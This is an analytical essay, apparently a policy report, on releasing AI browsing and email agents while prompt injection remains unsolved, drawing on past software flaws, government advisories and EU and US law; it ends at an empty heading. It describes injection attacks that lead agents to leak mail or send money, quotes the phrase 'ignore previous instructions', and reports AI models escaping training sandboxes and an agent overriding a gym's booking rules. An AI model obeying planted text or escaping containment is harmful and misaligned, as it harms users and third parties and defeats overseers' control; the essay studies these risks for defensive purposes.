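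For years, Office showed a warning bar with a button to enable macros. Microsoft's Kellie Eickmeyer, quoted by SC Media, acknowledged that people clicked it without realising what they were allowing, and that this could lead to malware and stolen data. Microsoft offered a setting that blocked macros from the internet, but left it off by default. Ducklin points out that home users and small businesses would have struggled to find it.

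The harm macros did is hard to measure. IT Brew's *After some block and forth Microsoft stops Office macros by default* (2022) quotes the security firm Expel, which found that 82% of the "pre-ransomware" incidents it saw in early 2022 began with either macro-enabled Word documents or zipped JavaScript files, a figure that doesn't separate the two. Another firm, Netskope, reported that malicious Office files made up 31% of the malware downloads it blocked.

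In 2022 Microsoft finally began blocking macros in Office files from the internet by default. According to Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office*, Windows attaches a label, the Mark of the Web, to files that come from the internet. When Office finds the label, it blocks the file's macros unless an exception applies, such as a signature from a publisher the user already trusts. The user can still remove the label in the file's properties, but can no longer enable the macros from the warning bar. The block is based on where the file came from, so Office doesn't have to determine whether a macro is malicious.

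Organisations that shared documents through cloud services complained that the new default blocked their own macros, and Microsoft withdrew it after less than 20 weeks. It resumed the rollout in July 2022, after rewriting its instructions. Customers on the slowest update schedule got the block in January 2023, and Office for Mac never got it.

### Plug-ins had to go

ActiveX was a Microsoft technology that let a website download a program, called a control, and run it on the visitor's computer. In January 1997 the Chaos Computer Club, a German hacker group, demonstrated on television how a control could steal money. *Electronic Funds Transfer without stealing PIN/TAN* (Weber-Wulff, 1997) describes a control that looked for the finance program Quicken and saved a transfer order in it. According to *ActiveX used as hacking tool* (Wingfield, 1997), the money would move the next time the user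 logged on to the bank. The thief never needed the user's PIN, because Quicken acted as a confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing its authority.

After hackers demonstrated in 1997 how much access ActiveX had to a user's system, Microsoft responded with a security page and a warning to be careful about downloads, American Banker's *Internet Banking Hits Another Security Snag* reported. In August 2000, twenty experts met at a workshop to identify when people could use ActiveX safely, and CERT Coordination Center's *Results of the Security in ActiveX Workshop* (2000) gave their advice on how to configure it. Cohen and Franco's *ActiveX Security* (2006) describes how Internet Explorer 7 reduced the number of controls enabled by default. But Microsoft began turning ActiveX off by default in its Microsoft 365 office programs only in April 2025, because of that same access to the user's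 system, according to TechRadar's *ActiveX is now being blocked by default in Microsoft 365* (2025).

Flash, a plug-in from Adobe, brought video, games and animation to web pages. Baker (2020), in *7 Infamous Moments in Adobe Flash's Security History*, counts more than 1,500 critical security holes over its life. In 2015, eight of the ten flaws that criminals' ready-made attack kits used most were in Flash, according to ITPro's *Adobe Flash Player is officially dead*. Adobe gave up on Flash for mobile devices in 2011 but kept patching the desktop version. Sophos' *Adobe Flash* attributes the continued patching mainly to pressure from users.

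Adobe announced in July 2017 that it would stop supporting Flash at the end of 2020, because open standards such as HTML5 had become good replacements. From 12 January 2021, it blocked Flash content from running. By then most people could watch videos and play games online without Flash.

### Spectre was lived with

Processors save time by guessing. When a program has to check something and the answer is slow to arrive, the processor guesses the result and works ahead. If it guessed wrong, it discards the work. Engineers had assumed that these mistakes didn't affect security, until Kocher, Genkin and colleagues (2018), in *Spectre Attacks*, showed how to steal data with them:

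1. The attacker gives a program several valid requests, so the processor learns to expect its safety check to pass.
2. He then makes an invalid request, for an item beyond the end of a list.
3. The processor guesses that the check will pass. It reads a secret byte from beyond the list and uses the byte's value to decide which part of memory to load next.
4. It discovers the mistake and discards the result, but the part of memory it loaded stays in the cache, a small store that the processor can read quickly.
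5. The attacker times how long each part of memory takes to read. The fast one reveals the byte.

The flaw affected Intel, AMD and ARM chips in billions of devices. Kocher and colleagues concluded that a sound solution would require changes to processor designs. They also wrote a JavaScript program that could read the memory of the browser process running it, so a hostile web page might steal data from another site that shared the process.

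Browser makers first responded to Spectre by making their timers less precise. Six months after the disclosure, Google turned on Site Isolation for 99% of Chrome's desktop users. Site Isolation gives each website its own process, so a successful attack can reach little worth stealing (Reis, 2018, *Mitigating Spectre with Site Isolation in Chrome*). It increased memory use by about 10% to 13%. Google could move so quickly partly because its engineers had already been working on this separation for several years.

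The underlying flaw remained. In *Spectre is here to stay*, Mcilroy, Sevcik and colleagues (2019) wrote that they knew of no comprehensive software fix and that Chrome had shifted its security model to isolating processes. Researchers are still working on defences, and *dfence* (2026) proposes new barriers to stop processors from guessing ahead when doing so would be dangerous.

By mid-2018, there was little evidence that attackers had used Spectre to steal data. Reis described attacks only as possible, and AskWoody's *New version of Chrome guards against Spectre-like attacks, but eats more memory* reported seeing no real use of the technique. This evidence is early and thin, and victims might not have noticed a theft.

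### Which of these does prompt injection resemble?

| Weakness | Publicly known | Why it stayed | What contained it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 1998 | Developers neglected the fix | Parameterised queries, available by 2004 | About 5 years to a fix, and over 10 before attacks declined |
| Office macros | 1995 | Customers relied on them | Blocking internet macros by default, 2022 | 27 years |
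| ActiveX | 1997 | It let web pages and documents do more | Disabled by default in Microsoft 365, 2025 | 28 years |
| Flash | Heavily attacked by 2015 | Users wanted it and replacements took time | Withdrawal, 2021 | At least 5 years |
| Spectre | 2018 | Guessing makes processors fast | Site Isolation in Chrome, 2018 | 6 months, with the flaw still present |

Prompt injection most resembles SQL injection in its cause, since in both a stranger's text is treated as a command. Some agent designs also resemble the fix for SQL injection. CaMeL sets the agent's program before any untrusted text arrives, much as a parameterised query sets the database command, but it makes the agent much less useful, while a parameterised query does everything the unsafe query did. That difference weakens the argument that a company releasing an agent without such a design is repeating the mistake of developers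 who ignored parameterised queries. David C doubts that prompt injection will ever have as complete a fix, and fears a wave of breaches like the one SQL injection caused if developers build language models into most applications without designing for prompt injection.

The argument for macros as a precedent is based on how people use the feature and how attackers abuse it. A stranger's document carries instructions that run with the user's authority, people keep the feature because it saves them work, and asking them to approve it often fails. If prompt injection is similar, changing a default setting could contain much of it. Software can usually tell that an email came from outside, even though it often can't tell whether the email is hostile. An email agent could therefore be blocked from sending messages once it has opened one from a stranger, unless the user has changed that setting.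 This would be more disruptive than blocking macros, because many users want an agent to act on what strangers send, while most people can read a document without its macros.

ActiveX is the closest match for the attack itself, because the 1997 control got a trusted program to misuse the user's bank access, and a hijacked browsing agent could do the same. If agents follow the same course as ActiveX, companies will patch them for years and eventually have to withdraw them. Flash's history suggests that withdrawal happens when a safer replacement can do the same work. For some tasks, an agent could use a direct connection to a shop or airline that accepts only a few kinds of order, instead of browsing the site, but nothing yet replaces an agent that can use any website.

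The processor vulnerability Spectre is the best precedent for those who defend release. It stems from the same design that makes processors fast, just as prompt injection stems from the readiness to follow written instructions that makes a model useful. Chrome's engineers assumed that some Spectre attacks would succeed, so they used Site Isolation to move valuable data out of reach by keeping different sites in separate processes. Most websites still worked as before, but separating the sites an agent uses would prevent many of the tasks people want it for. Browsing agents also undo some of Site Isolation's protection by bringing together data that Chrome keeps apart. Prompt injection can also take much less skill than exploiting Spectre, because an attack can be a sentence of plain English.

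Prompt injection may well be as permanent as Spectre, and it is about as easy to attempt as a macro attack, which makes it worse than either precedent. Isolation and restrictive defaults are therefore more promising than waiting for a fix, but people would have to accept agents that do less.

### Does past practice justify release?

The argument that we have always shipped insecure software rules out one extreme position, that nobody should release a product until its known type of flaw is gone. SQL injection was still near the top of MITRE's list 27 years after Forristal described it. That rule would have kept databases off the web all that time, and few people would think the added safety was worth it.

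It doesn't follow that companies were right to release those products in the form they did. A product can do much more good than harm and still be worse than a safer version that its maker could have sold. Suppose macros bring benefits B and cause harm H each year, and that blocking those from the internet loses a share f of the benefits but prevents a share g of the harm. Blocking them is better if

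gH > fB

If macros provide a benefit of 100 and cause harm of 20, and blocking internet macros would remove 5% of the benefit and 50% of the harm (all invented figures), then unrestricted macros produce a net gain of 80. That looks like a success, but blocking internet macros would raise the gain to 85. The complaints in 2022 show that blocking did remove some of the benefit, and Microsoft may have had reasonable doubts about the balance in earlier years. But it already had the setting, and its customers getting by without it for so long doesn't show that leaving it off was right.

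The software makers' position is harder to defend for SQL injection. The fix took away nothing users wanted, so the benefits of putting databases online can't justify leaving the fix out.

The software industry's survival also doesn't show that anyone compensated the victims of these weaknesses. Most of the people whose data Cl0p stole had probably never heard of MOVEit, let alone chosen it, because organisations that used the program, or dealt with someone who did, held their data. CISA and the FBI wrote that customers, the economy and national security were "bearing the brunt" of software makers' decisions to leave security out. An email agent's user could similarly expose correspondents who gained nothing from the agent. If past practice left such people to absorb the losses, that is a reason not to repeat it with agents.

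Chip makers also had an excuse for Spectre that companies releasing agents don't have. They had sold billions of processors before researchers discovered the flaw, and they couldn't realistically have recalled them all. OpenAI called prompt injection unsolved the day after it launched Atlas, when customers had hardly begun to depend on the agent.

Restrictions are easiest to introduce before customers depend on a feature. By 2022 so many organisations relied on macros that Microsoft suspended a long-awaited security change because of the trouble it caused. A company that lets an email agent send messages unattended now, intending to restrict it if attacks become common, may find that its customers object just as strongly.

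## What do governments advise, and what does the law require?

Government security agencies have so far mainly told organisations to keep agents away from sensitive work. None of the guidance described here bans companies from selling agents, but governments could restrict agents before customers come to depend on them.

### Advice for organisations

In his December 2025 post on prompt injection, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises security teams and risk owners to treat it as a residual risk that no product can remove. He tells them to beware of products whose sellers claim they can "stop" prompt injection, and to prefer suppliers who understand how their products reduce it. He is also wary of filters that block known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", because attackers can reword them endlessly.

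He would put more effort into fixed rules outside the model that limit what the system can do. He also recommends detailed logs, possibly including everything the model reads and writes. Attackers usually have to refine an attack, so failed tool calls may reveal it early. Logging helps less against an attacker who has practised on his own copy of the agent, since the victim's logs may contain only the attempt that worked. He doubts that language models suit systems that can't tolerate the remaining risk, but leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to tolerate.

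Five months later, six agencies from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, gave stricter advice, which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) recommends that organisations use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never grant them broad or unrestricted access. Read literally, this would keep agents out of most work mailboxes, which nearly always contain something sensitive, but the agencies probably don't mean to go that far. One of their examples of excessive permission is an email assistant that can write to any inbox, which suggests they might accept one confined to its user's own.

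They describe an organisation that lets an agent handle purchasing and gives it broad access to finances, email and contracts. An attacker takes over one of the agent's minor tools and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every step.

The agencies want a person to approve any action whose consequences would be serious or hard to reverse, and they want the system's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions those are. They also recommend starting with little access and widening it as evaluation results justify. This is another form of staged release, with the customer controlling the stages. But the agencies also warn that gaps in current evaluation methods can make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security, so an organisation that took the warning seriously might never find grounds to widen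 access.

The US standards institute NIST is still gathering evidence. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran early experiments on agent hijacking, its term for an injection that makes an agent do something harmful. NIST reports that many agents are vulnerable and that tests must adapt as defences improve. In January 2026 the centre asked developers, businesses and researchers how to secure agents. NIST (2026) said the answers would inform "voluntary guidelines".

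### Warnings about OpenClaw

The free agent OpenClaw, which spread quickly in early 2026, drew blunter warnings, some addressed to ordinary users. According to osna.fm's *BSI Issues AI‑Agent Security Guidelines, Urges IT Experts Only to Use OpenClaw*, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) recommended it only for IT professionals who know how to secure a server, and advised them to run it on a separate machine or in a sandbox. In February, the Dutch data protection authority warned of major security risks. The Dutch government later told parliament, in answers published by the publisher 1848, that assistants with access to many apps could lead to hijacked accounts and data leaks.

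China issued several sets of advice within a month. Its computer emergency response team warned that instructions hidden in a web page could make OpenClaw leak sensitive information, The Hacker News (2026) reported. A platform run by the industry ministry published "six dos and six don'ts", which include installing official updates, limiting exposure to the internet and giving OpenClaw only the permissions it needs, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (March 12)* (2026). For offices, the Chinese text in Huanqiu's *工信部:使用“龙虾”“六要六不要”!* (2026) also lists a separate network segment, complete logs and a ban on unapproved copies. *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks* (Cui, 2026) describes later guidelines that tell individuals to keep OpenClaw off their everyday work computers and not to use it with sensitive personal data.

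Chinese authorities may also have gone beyond advice. Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026) reports that government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, received notices against installing OpenClaw on office devices. The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026) reports that some employees couldn't install it even on personal phones using the company's network. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources, and Reuters could not immediately verify the report.

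Singapore's advice is the most practical for someone who wants to use such an agent anyway. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026) recommends that individuals keep passwords, financial records and personal information out of the agent's reach, and identify steps that need human approval. It recommends that organisations require approval before the agent sends anything externally, and that they enforce this through the system's controls, because an instruction in the prompt isn't enough. They should then test the approval step by trying to bypass it.

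Many of these warnings concern ordinary software flaws. heise online's *Over 60 security vulnerabilities in AI assistant OpenClaw resolved* mentions a list of 67 flaws from the BSI's emergency response team. The warnings are therefore weak evidence about Claude in Chrome or ChatGPT's extension, which come from companies with security staff. But Singapore's advice to keep passwords and financial records away from the agent would make sense for those products too, and it is hard to follow when the agent works in the user's logged-in browser. A user could give the agent a separate browser profile with no saved logins, but the agent would then lose much of its usefulness.

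### Who gets the advice, and does it bind anyone?

| Authority | Audience | Advice | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK's NCSC, December 2025 | Security professionals | Manage the risk; avoid language models where it is intolerable | No |
| Five Eyes agencies, May 2026 | Government, critical infrastructure and industry, including developers and vendors | Restrict agents to low-risk tasks | No |
| Germany's BSI | People considering OpenClaw | Avoid it unless you are an IT professional | No |
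| China's industry ministry platform and emergency response team, March 2026 | Individuals, businesses, cloud providers and developers | Restrict and isolate OpenClaw | No |
| Notices within the Chinese state, March 2026 | Staff of agencies and state-owned companies | Avoid OpenClaw on office devices | Reportedly, for some staff |
| Singapore's Cyber Security Agency, May 2026 | Individuals and organisations | Restrict OpenClaw | No |
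| Australian Signals Directorate, August 2026 | Individuals, businesses and government | Restrict agents to low-risk tasks | No |

Australia's August notice is the only one in the table that gives individuals advice about agents in general. It advises them to give agents only low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to review what the agents do. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) issued it after ABC News reported that an agent had altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. The agent also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo the change. Nobody had hijacked the agent, which was trying to do what its user wanted.

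That advice is sound, but consumers must decide for themselves whether a personal mailbox counts as sensitive. Meanwhile, the companies advertise agents that tidy mailboxes.

The Five Eyes agencies give agent developers plenty of engineering advice, such as attacking their own products, setting safe defaults and keeping logs. But the agencies don't state how well an agent should resist prompt injection before a company sells it. A company could follow nearly all their recommendations and still decide for itself whether an attack success rate of 1% or 0.01% is low enough.

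### "Known exploitable vulnerabilities"

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to a legal rule about release. It covers "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software that connects to a device or network. The *Annexes to the Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* require manufacturers, on the basis of a risk assessment and "where applicable", to make these products available "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". A company that breaks the Act's essential requirements can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

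That rule doesn't apply yet. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), reporting duties began on 11 September 2026 and most other obligations take effect on 11 December 2027. Products on the market before then have to meet the main requirements only if their makers substantially modify them afterwards. Companies change their agents so often that this exemption may not last long.

Whether the Act covers an agent depends partly on how it is delivered, so two agents with the same access to the same mailbox could face different rules. This is interpretation, not settled law. The Act lists browsers among its "important" products, so it almost certainly covers Comet, and it probably covers an extension that the user installs. The language model usually runs on the company's servers, but the Act treats remote processing as part of a product if the manufacturer is responsible for it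 and the product couldn't perform one of its functions without it. An email agent that people use only through a website may fall outside the Act, which generally doesn't cover online services on their own.

It is less clear whether prompt injection counts as a known exploitable vulnerability. The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit, and considers it exploitable if an adversary could use it effectively "under practical operational conditions". Prompt injection seems to fit both definitions, and the companies can hardly deny knowing about it. But if it does count, no current browsing agent could lawfully enter the EU market after December 2027, and lawmakers would presumably have said so if they had wanted to ban a whole class of products. Sorena's *Known exploitable vulnerabilities at launch*, a guide to complying with the Act,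 notes that the Act doesn't require a product to be free of all vulnerabilities.

I think a narrower reading is more likely to prevail. A language model's general tendency to follow planted text would belong in the risk assessment, along with the measures that limit the damage. A specific attack that the manufacturer knows works on its product would count as a known exploitable vulnerability. Under this reading, a manufacturer that closed a report of a working attack without acting, as LayerX says Perplexity did, and then shipped a new version in 2028 would have to explain how that version complied with the law.

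Even then, regulators would have to decide whether retraining a model against one attack counts as a fix. Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) describes the European Commission's July 2026 guidance on the Act as non-binding, though regulators are expected to consult it. According to Freshfields, a manufacturer deciding whether to fix a known exploitable vulnerability immediately should weigh its severity, ease of exploitation and potential harm against any genuine reason for a short delay. That test is suited to flaws with a patch on the way, so it gives little help with one that may never have a complete fix.

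The reporting duty may be more useful in the meantime. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product, or a severe security incident, has 24 hours to warn the authorities, and it must also inform affected users. This applies to products already on sale. If the maker of a covered agent learned that criminals were stealing mail through it, the maker could no longer keep the attack secret in the EU. But the duty begins only when the company learns of the attack, so hijackings that nobody notices would go unreported.

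The EU's AI Act is less direct. The Dutch government told the Tweede Kamer (2026), the lower house of parliament, that the Act requires providers of the most capable models to identify and reduce systemic risks. It said that far-reaching autonomy and the ability to interact with other software might create such risks. Most individual hijackings would be far too small to count as systemic risks.

### What a hijacked user in the EU would have to prove

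The EU's new product liability directive replaces one from 1985 and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A victim has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must take cybersecurity requirements into account. The companies' warnings may give them only limited protection because, according to the directive's preamble, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. A company would have trouble arguing that nobody could have discovered the defect, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both written about it at length. A criminal's part in the attack doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability, but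 the user's own carelessness can.

Victims would normally struggle most to prove the cause, because few home users have logs. Under the directive, courts can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the victim shows that it is likely.

The directive's main gap is that it covers only death, injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that the victim doesn't use for professional purposes. If an agent obeys a planted email and deletes years of family correspondence that has no backup, its owner can probably claim the cost of restoring it. If the agent instead pays €5,000 to a stranger, the loss is purely financial, so the owner probably can't claim it under the directive. If the agent sends the owner's medical correspondence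 to a thief, the invasion of privacy isn't enough by itself for a claim either. The directive therefore seems to leave out stolen money and stolen mail, which are what most people fear from a hijacked agent.

The person whose email leaked and the people who wrote to her might do better under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which allows compensation for distress as well as financial loss. They would have to show that whoever was legally responsible for processing the data had broken the rules. It isn't obvious whether that would be the AI company, the user's employer or, because the GDPR exempts purely personal activities, nobody.

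### American consumer law and negligence

The United States has no equivalent of the EU's rule on known vulnerabilities, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

How this applies to agents is again a matter of interpretation. The companies tell users that the risk isn't zero, which protects them fairly well from a charge of deception but less from a charge of unfairness. A consumer can't reasonably avoid an instruction in invisible text, although the company could reply that he could have avoided connecting his mailbox. The FTC would then have to show that the injury outweighs the benefits, and neither side has published much evidence on that. Consumers can't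 sue under this federal law, but many states have similar laws that let them.

A victim could also sue for negligence, which means showing that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the loss. American courts sometimes use a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of taking it, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent and L is the size of the loss. Suppose holding all mail to new recipients for the user's approval would cost a company and its customers $1 million a year in work and inconvenience. If it would prevent 400 hijackings a year at an average loss of $5,000, the expected saving is $2 million, and leaving it out looks negligent. If it would prevent only 100, the saving is $500,000 and the company has acted reasonably. These figures are invented, and a court would struggle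 to find real ones, because the companies don't publish how many hijackings they detect.

A victim suing for negligence could easily use the companies' public statements to show that they foresaw such attacks. Other parts of the claim would be harder to establish, because many states don't allow negligence claims for purely financial losses, and a victim whose mail leaked might have no loss that a court can measure.

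A user who loses money might have a better chance of recovering it from the bank. US law limits a consumer's liability for unauthorised electronic transfers, often to $50 if he reports them promptly. But the limit doesn't normally apply to transfers by someone to whom the consumer gave the means of access. A bank could argue that the user gave the agent his login, and the user could reply that the transfer was started by a stranger to whom he gave nothing. The statute dates from 1978 and wasn't written with hijacked software agents in mind.

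### What users sign away

Contracts settle many of these questions before they reach court. Anthropic's and Google's terms make users responsible for what an agent does. Contracts can also limit how much a company pays if it is at fault. In the December 2024 version of its terms of use for customers outside Europe, OpenAI capped its liability at the greater of $100 or what the customer had paid for the service in the previous 12 months. For someone paying $20 a month, the cap comes to $240, less than the $5,000 that one injection found by Unit 42 was written to make agents send.

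The law limits such terms. In the EU, a contract can't exclude liability under the product liability directive, and courts can refuse to enforce unfair terms against consumers. Some American states also restrict what a company can disclaim. A contract between a user and an AI company can't take away the rights of people who never signed it. If an agent leaks a friend's letters, the friend hasn't agreed to a $240 cap, but she still needs a law that gives her a claim.

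### Whose act is it?

The first US appeals court ruling on browsing agents and federal computer-fraud law concerned an agent that did what its user wanted. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) recounts that Amazon sued Perplexity because Comet's agent shopped in customers' password-protected accounts without identifying itself as an AI. In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to stop, holding that Amazon was likely to win because it hadn't authorised the access, even if its customers had.

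The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed the injunction in August. It held that the user, not the AI tool, "accesses" the website, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). The court wrote that the agent "cannot operate wholly independently" because it relies on direction from the user and instructions from Perplexity's servers, in a passage included in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026). Retail Insight Network reports that the court also thought an injunction would restrict the development of emerging AI technology, and that it limited its ruling to the facts it had at the time.

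I don't think this decision establishes that whatever an agent does in a user's account is the user's own act, though a company might cite it to argue that. The court was deciding who enters a website under an anti-hacking law, not who pays when something goes wrong. Its reasoning also depends partly on the user directing the agent, and a hijacked agent follows a stranger's directions.

The same uncertainty affects purchases. A US federal law on electronic contracts allows software to form a contract if the software's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". If an agent followed the instructions on one planted page to buy running shoes, the shopper and the shop would dispute whether the purchase was attributable to the shopper.

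Courts seem unlikely to accept that the agent alone is responsible. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its website chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and made the airline compensate a passenger whom the chatbot had misinformed about fares. Air Canada was the obvious party to hold responsible because it had chosen the chatbot and put it on its own website. With a browsing agent, one party builds and runs the software and another gives it the task, and the Canadian ruling doesn't establish how to choose between them.

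## Does releasing these agents set a precedent for other unsolved AI safety problems?

Regulators and courts haven't said how well an agent must resist injection, so companies mostly decide for themselves when to sell one. One worry is that these decisions will make it easier to release later AI systems with more dangerous flaws. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Prompt injection is a known failure of models to obey the right party.
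2. Companies released agents without a solution to it.
3. Few visible disasters followed.
4. So companies and the public learn that an unsolved safety problem need not delay a release.

Prompt injection is connected to alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act on human intentions and values. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that in October 2026 OpenAI revised its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, and made faithfulness to human intent its foundation. OpenAI added that current models don't yet fully meet the new version. A model that obeys a stranger's email clearly falls short of it. Schneier, in *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, describes prompt injection as a general weakness of language models and calls some of the successful tricks "absurdly obvious".

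But prompt injection is only a partial precedent for other alignment problems, because a model that is fooled is different from one that disobeys. The agent that sent the resignation letter in OpenAI's demonstration had mistaken a stranger's instruction for a legitimate one. If it had known its user would object and sent the letter anyway, training it to spot forged instructions might not have helped.

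The second step is clearly true, and the third is true of the public record, though email thefts may go unnoticed. The conclusion is harder to establish because it is a claim about what people learn. Companies do appeal to precedent. OpenAI's Dane Stuckey, for example, compared agents with the virus-prone computers of the early 2000s. But citing a precedent doesn't show that it influenced the decision, since the executive might have made the same decision without it.

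### How NASA came to accept a faulty seal

The best-known account of how organisations come to accept a danger is by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* (Hond, 2025) recounts that engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the shuttle's solid rocket boosters, warned before the launch that cold weather could endanger the boosters' rubber O-ring seals.

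NASA already knew that the O-rings were a problem, and engineers had tried to solve it by adding heat-resistant putty as a further sealant. The shuttle kept returning safely, so the repeated fixes seemed to work, and NASA came to regard the problem as an acceptable risk. By the night before the launch, according to Hond, the engineers didn't have enough data to persuade managers that flying was unsafe. In effect, the engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, although managers might have been expected to prove that it was safe.

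Vaughan calls this process the normalisation of deviance. People inside an organisation become so used to departures from a safety norm that they stop seeing them as departures. She had expected to find managers breaking rules, but she told Times Higher Education that what looked like violations were "completely consistent with NASA rules". *The Challenger Launch Decision* therefore treats the disaster as a mistake, not misconduct. On her account, replacing the managers wouldn't have removed the cause.

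The shuttle's record was also weaker evidence than it seemed. Challenger's last launch was the programme's 25th, and the previous 24 flights had all come back. If each flight had the same independent chance of disaster, 24 safe returns would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a chance as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 12%

The final launch was also colder than any before it, so the earlier flights said little about how the seals would behave that morning.

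In 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI. He observes, in a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, that companies treat the outputs of language models "as if they were reliable, predictable, and safe", although those outputs are partly random and sometimes influenced by an attacker. Willison, who had been worrying about the same thing, wonders whether anyone will care without a headline-grabbing case of prompt injection causing real economic harm.

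Rehberger's comparison fits some of the companies' behaviour. Anthropic's extension first asked for approval before every action and later let a classifier approve most of them. Atlas's agent couldn't download files at launch, but OpenAI's later Chrome extension can. Each new power builds on the record of agents that had fewer powers, much as NASA relied on warmer flights when it decided to launch in the cold.

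Vaughan's account fits these companies less well in other ways. Anthropic's newest models resist attacks far better than the model in its 2025 pilot, so some of the added freedom may be justified. The companies also openly say that prompt injection is unsolved, whereas the engineers and managers Vaughan studied had collectively persuaded themselves that the seals were acceptable. A company that had normalised the risk would keep widening an agent's powers regardless of test results. One that was still learning would sometimes remove powers, as Anthropic did when it stopped Claude's web-fetching tool from following links on pages it had fetched.

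### The case for learning while the stakes are low

Defenders of early release can argue that it sets a good precedent. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* argues that people can keep control of AI without drastic policy measures or technical breakthroughs. If so, companies can manage flaws they can't remove, and dealing with prompt injection gives them practice at it.

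The harm from a hijacked agent is usually limited to what one user's accounts can do, and some of it is reversible. If an agent emails the user's chief executive a bizarre resignation letter, for example, the chief executive will probably call the user before accepting it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from April 2025, argues that when AI is misused for cyberattacks or for biological or chemical harm, a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, and people will probably notice small-scale misuse before anyone attempts it on a large scale. A company that discovers injection attacks through a few bad purchases could likewise fix its defences before agents control anything more important.

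How good this argument is depends on how much damage an attack does before the company stops it. That is roughly

H = r × t × L

where r is the number of hijackings a day, t is the number of days until the company notices and blocks the attack, and L is the average loss. With 20 hijackings a day, three days to stop them and an average loss of $500, the lesson costs $30,000. With 2,000 a day, 60 days and $5,000 each, it costs $600 million. All these figures are invented, but each of the three numbers could grow as agents become more popular and more powerful, or as attackers learn to hide.

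Financial losses are also the easiest to undo. The argument for learning from early releases doesn't hold for an agent whose first serious hijacking would cause irreversible harm, such as one that could publish a hospital's patient records. It also doesn't hold for software that people run themselves, like OpenClaw, because nobody can withdraw every copy.

Detecting an attack quickly may not be enough to stop it quickly. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model escaped a training environment meant to keep it offline and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half hours after the alert. OpenAI had only one run to stop, on its own computers, and an agent working in millions of customers' browsers would be harder to halt.

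### Have companies learned to build limits outside the model?

The most hopeful version of the defence is that companies learn from prompt injection not to rely entirely on a model's good behaviour. OpenAI now applies that principle well beyond browsing agents. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes several layers of protection that change as a model moves from research to staff use and then to public release, with a safety review before each move. During training, when OpenAI is least sure of a model's alignment, it relies mostly on isolation and monitoring.

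In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* notes that such incidents have largely come from internal evaluations, not customer use. These incidents support the idea that companies learn from failures, but not that they need to expose customers to those failures.

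Capable models can also get around external restrictions. Before resuming training, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape its restricted environments. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found vulnerabilities in almost every service that still gave them limited internet access. Some agents escaped by exploiting previously unknown flaws in open-source software, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws and found no easy way for agents to reach the internet while evading its monitors.

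The strongest designs for email agents assume that a model fooled by prompt injection can't break the ordinary software around it. That assumption is reasonable for a model that can only use a "send" button. It is less safe for a model that can find new security holes, since an attacker who hijacked it could direct it to attack the software meant to contain it. Companies may therefore learn a containment method from today's agents that needs much more work by the time the stakes are high.

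Developers have also become more cautious about letting agents onto the public web in their own testing and training than in their customers' browsers. Google calls it "irresponsible" to do this during testing, because an agent with unfettered access can cause harm. OpenAI has cut off live internet access during its most advanced training, yet customers' agents routinely read the public web. The companies can fairly reply that a finished product has safeguards and far less freedom than a model in training. That addresses the harm agents do to outsiders, but not the risk to users from what outsiders write.

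### What stopped a release in 2026

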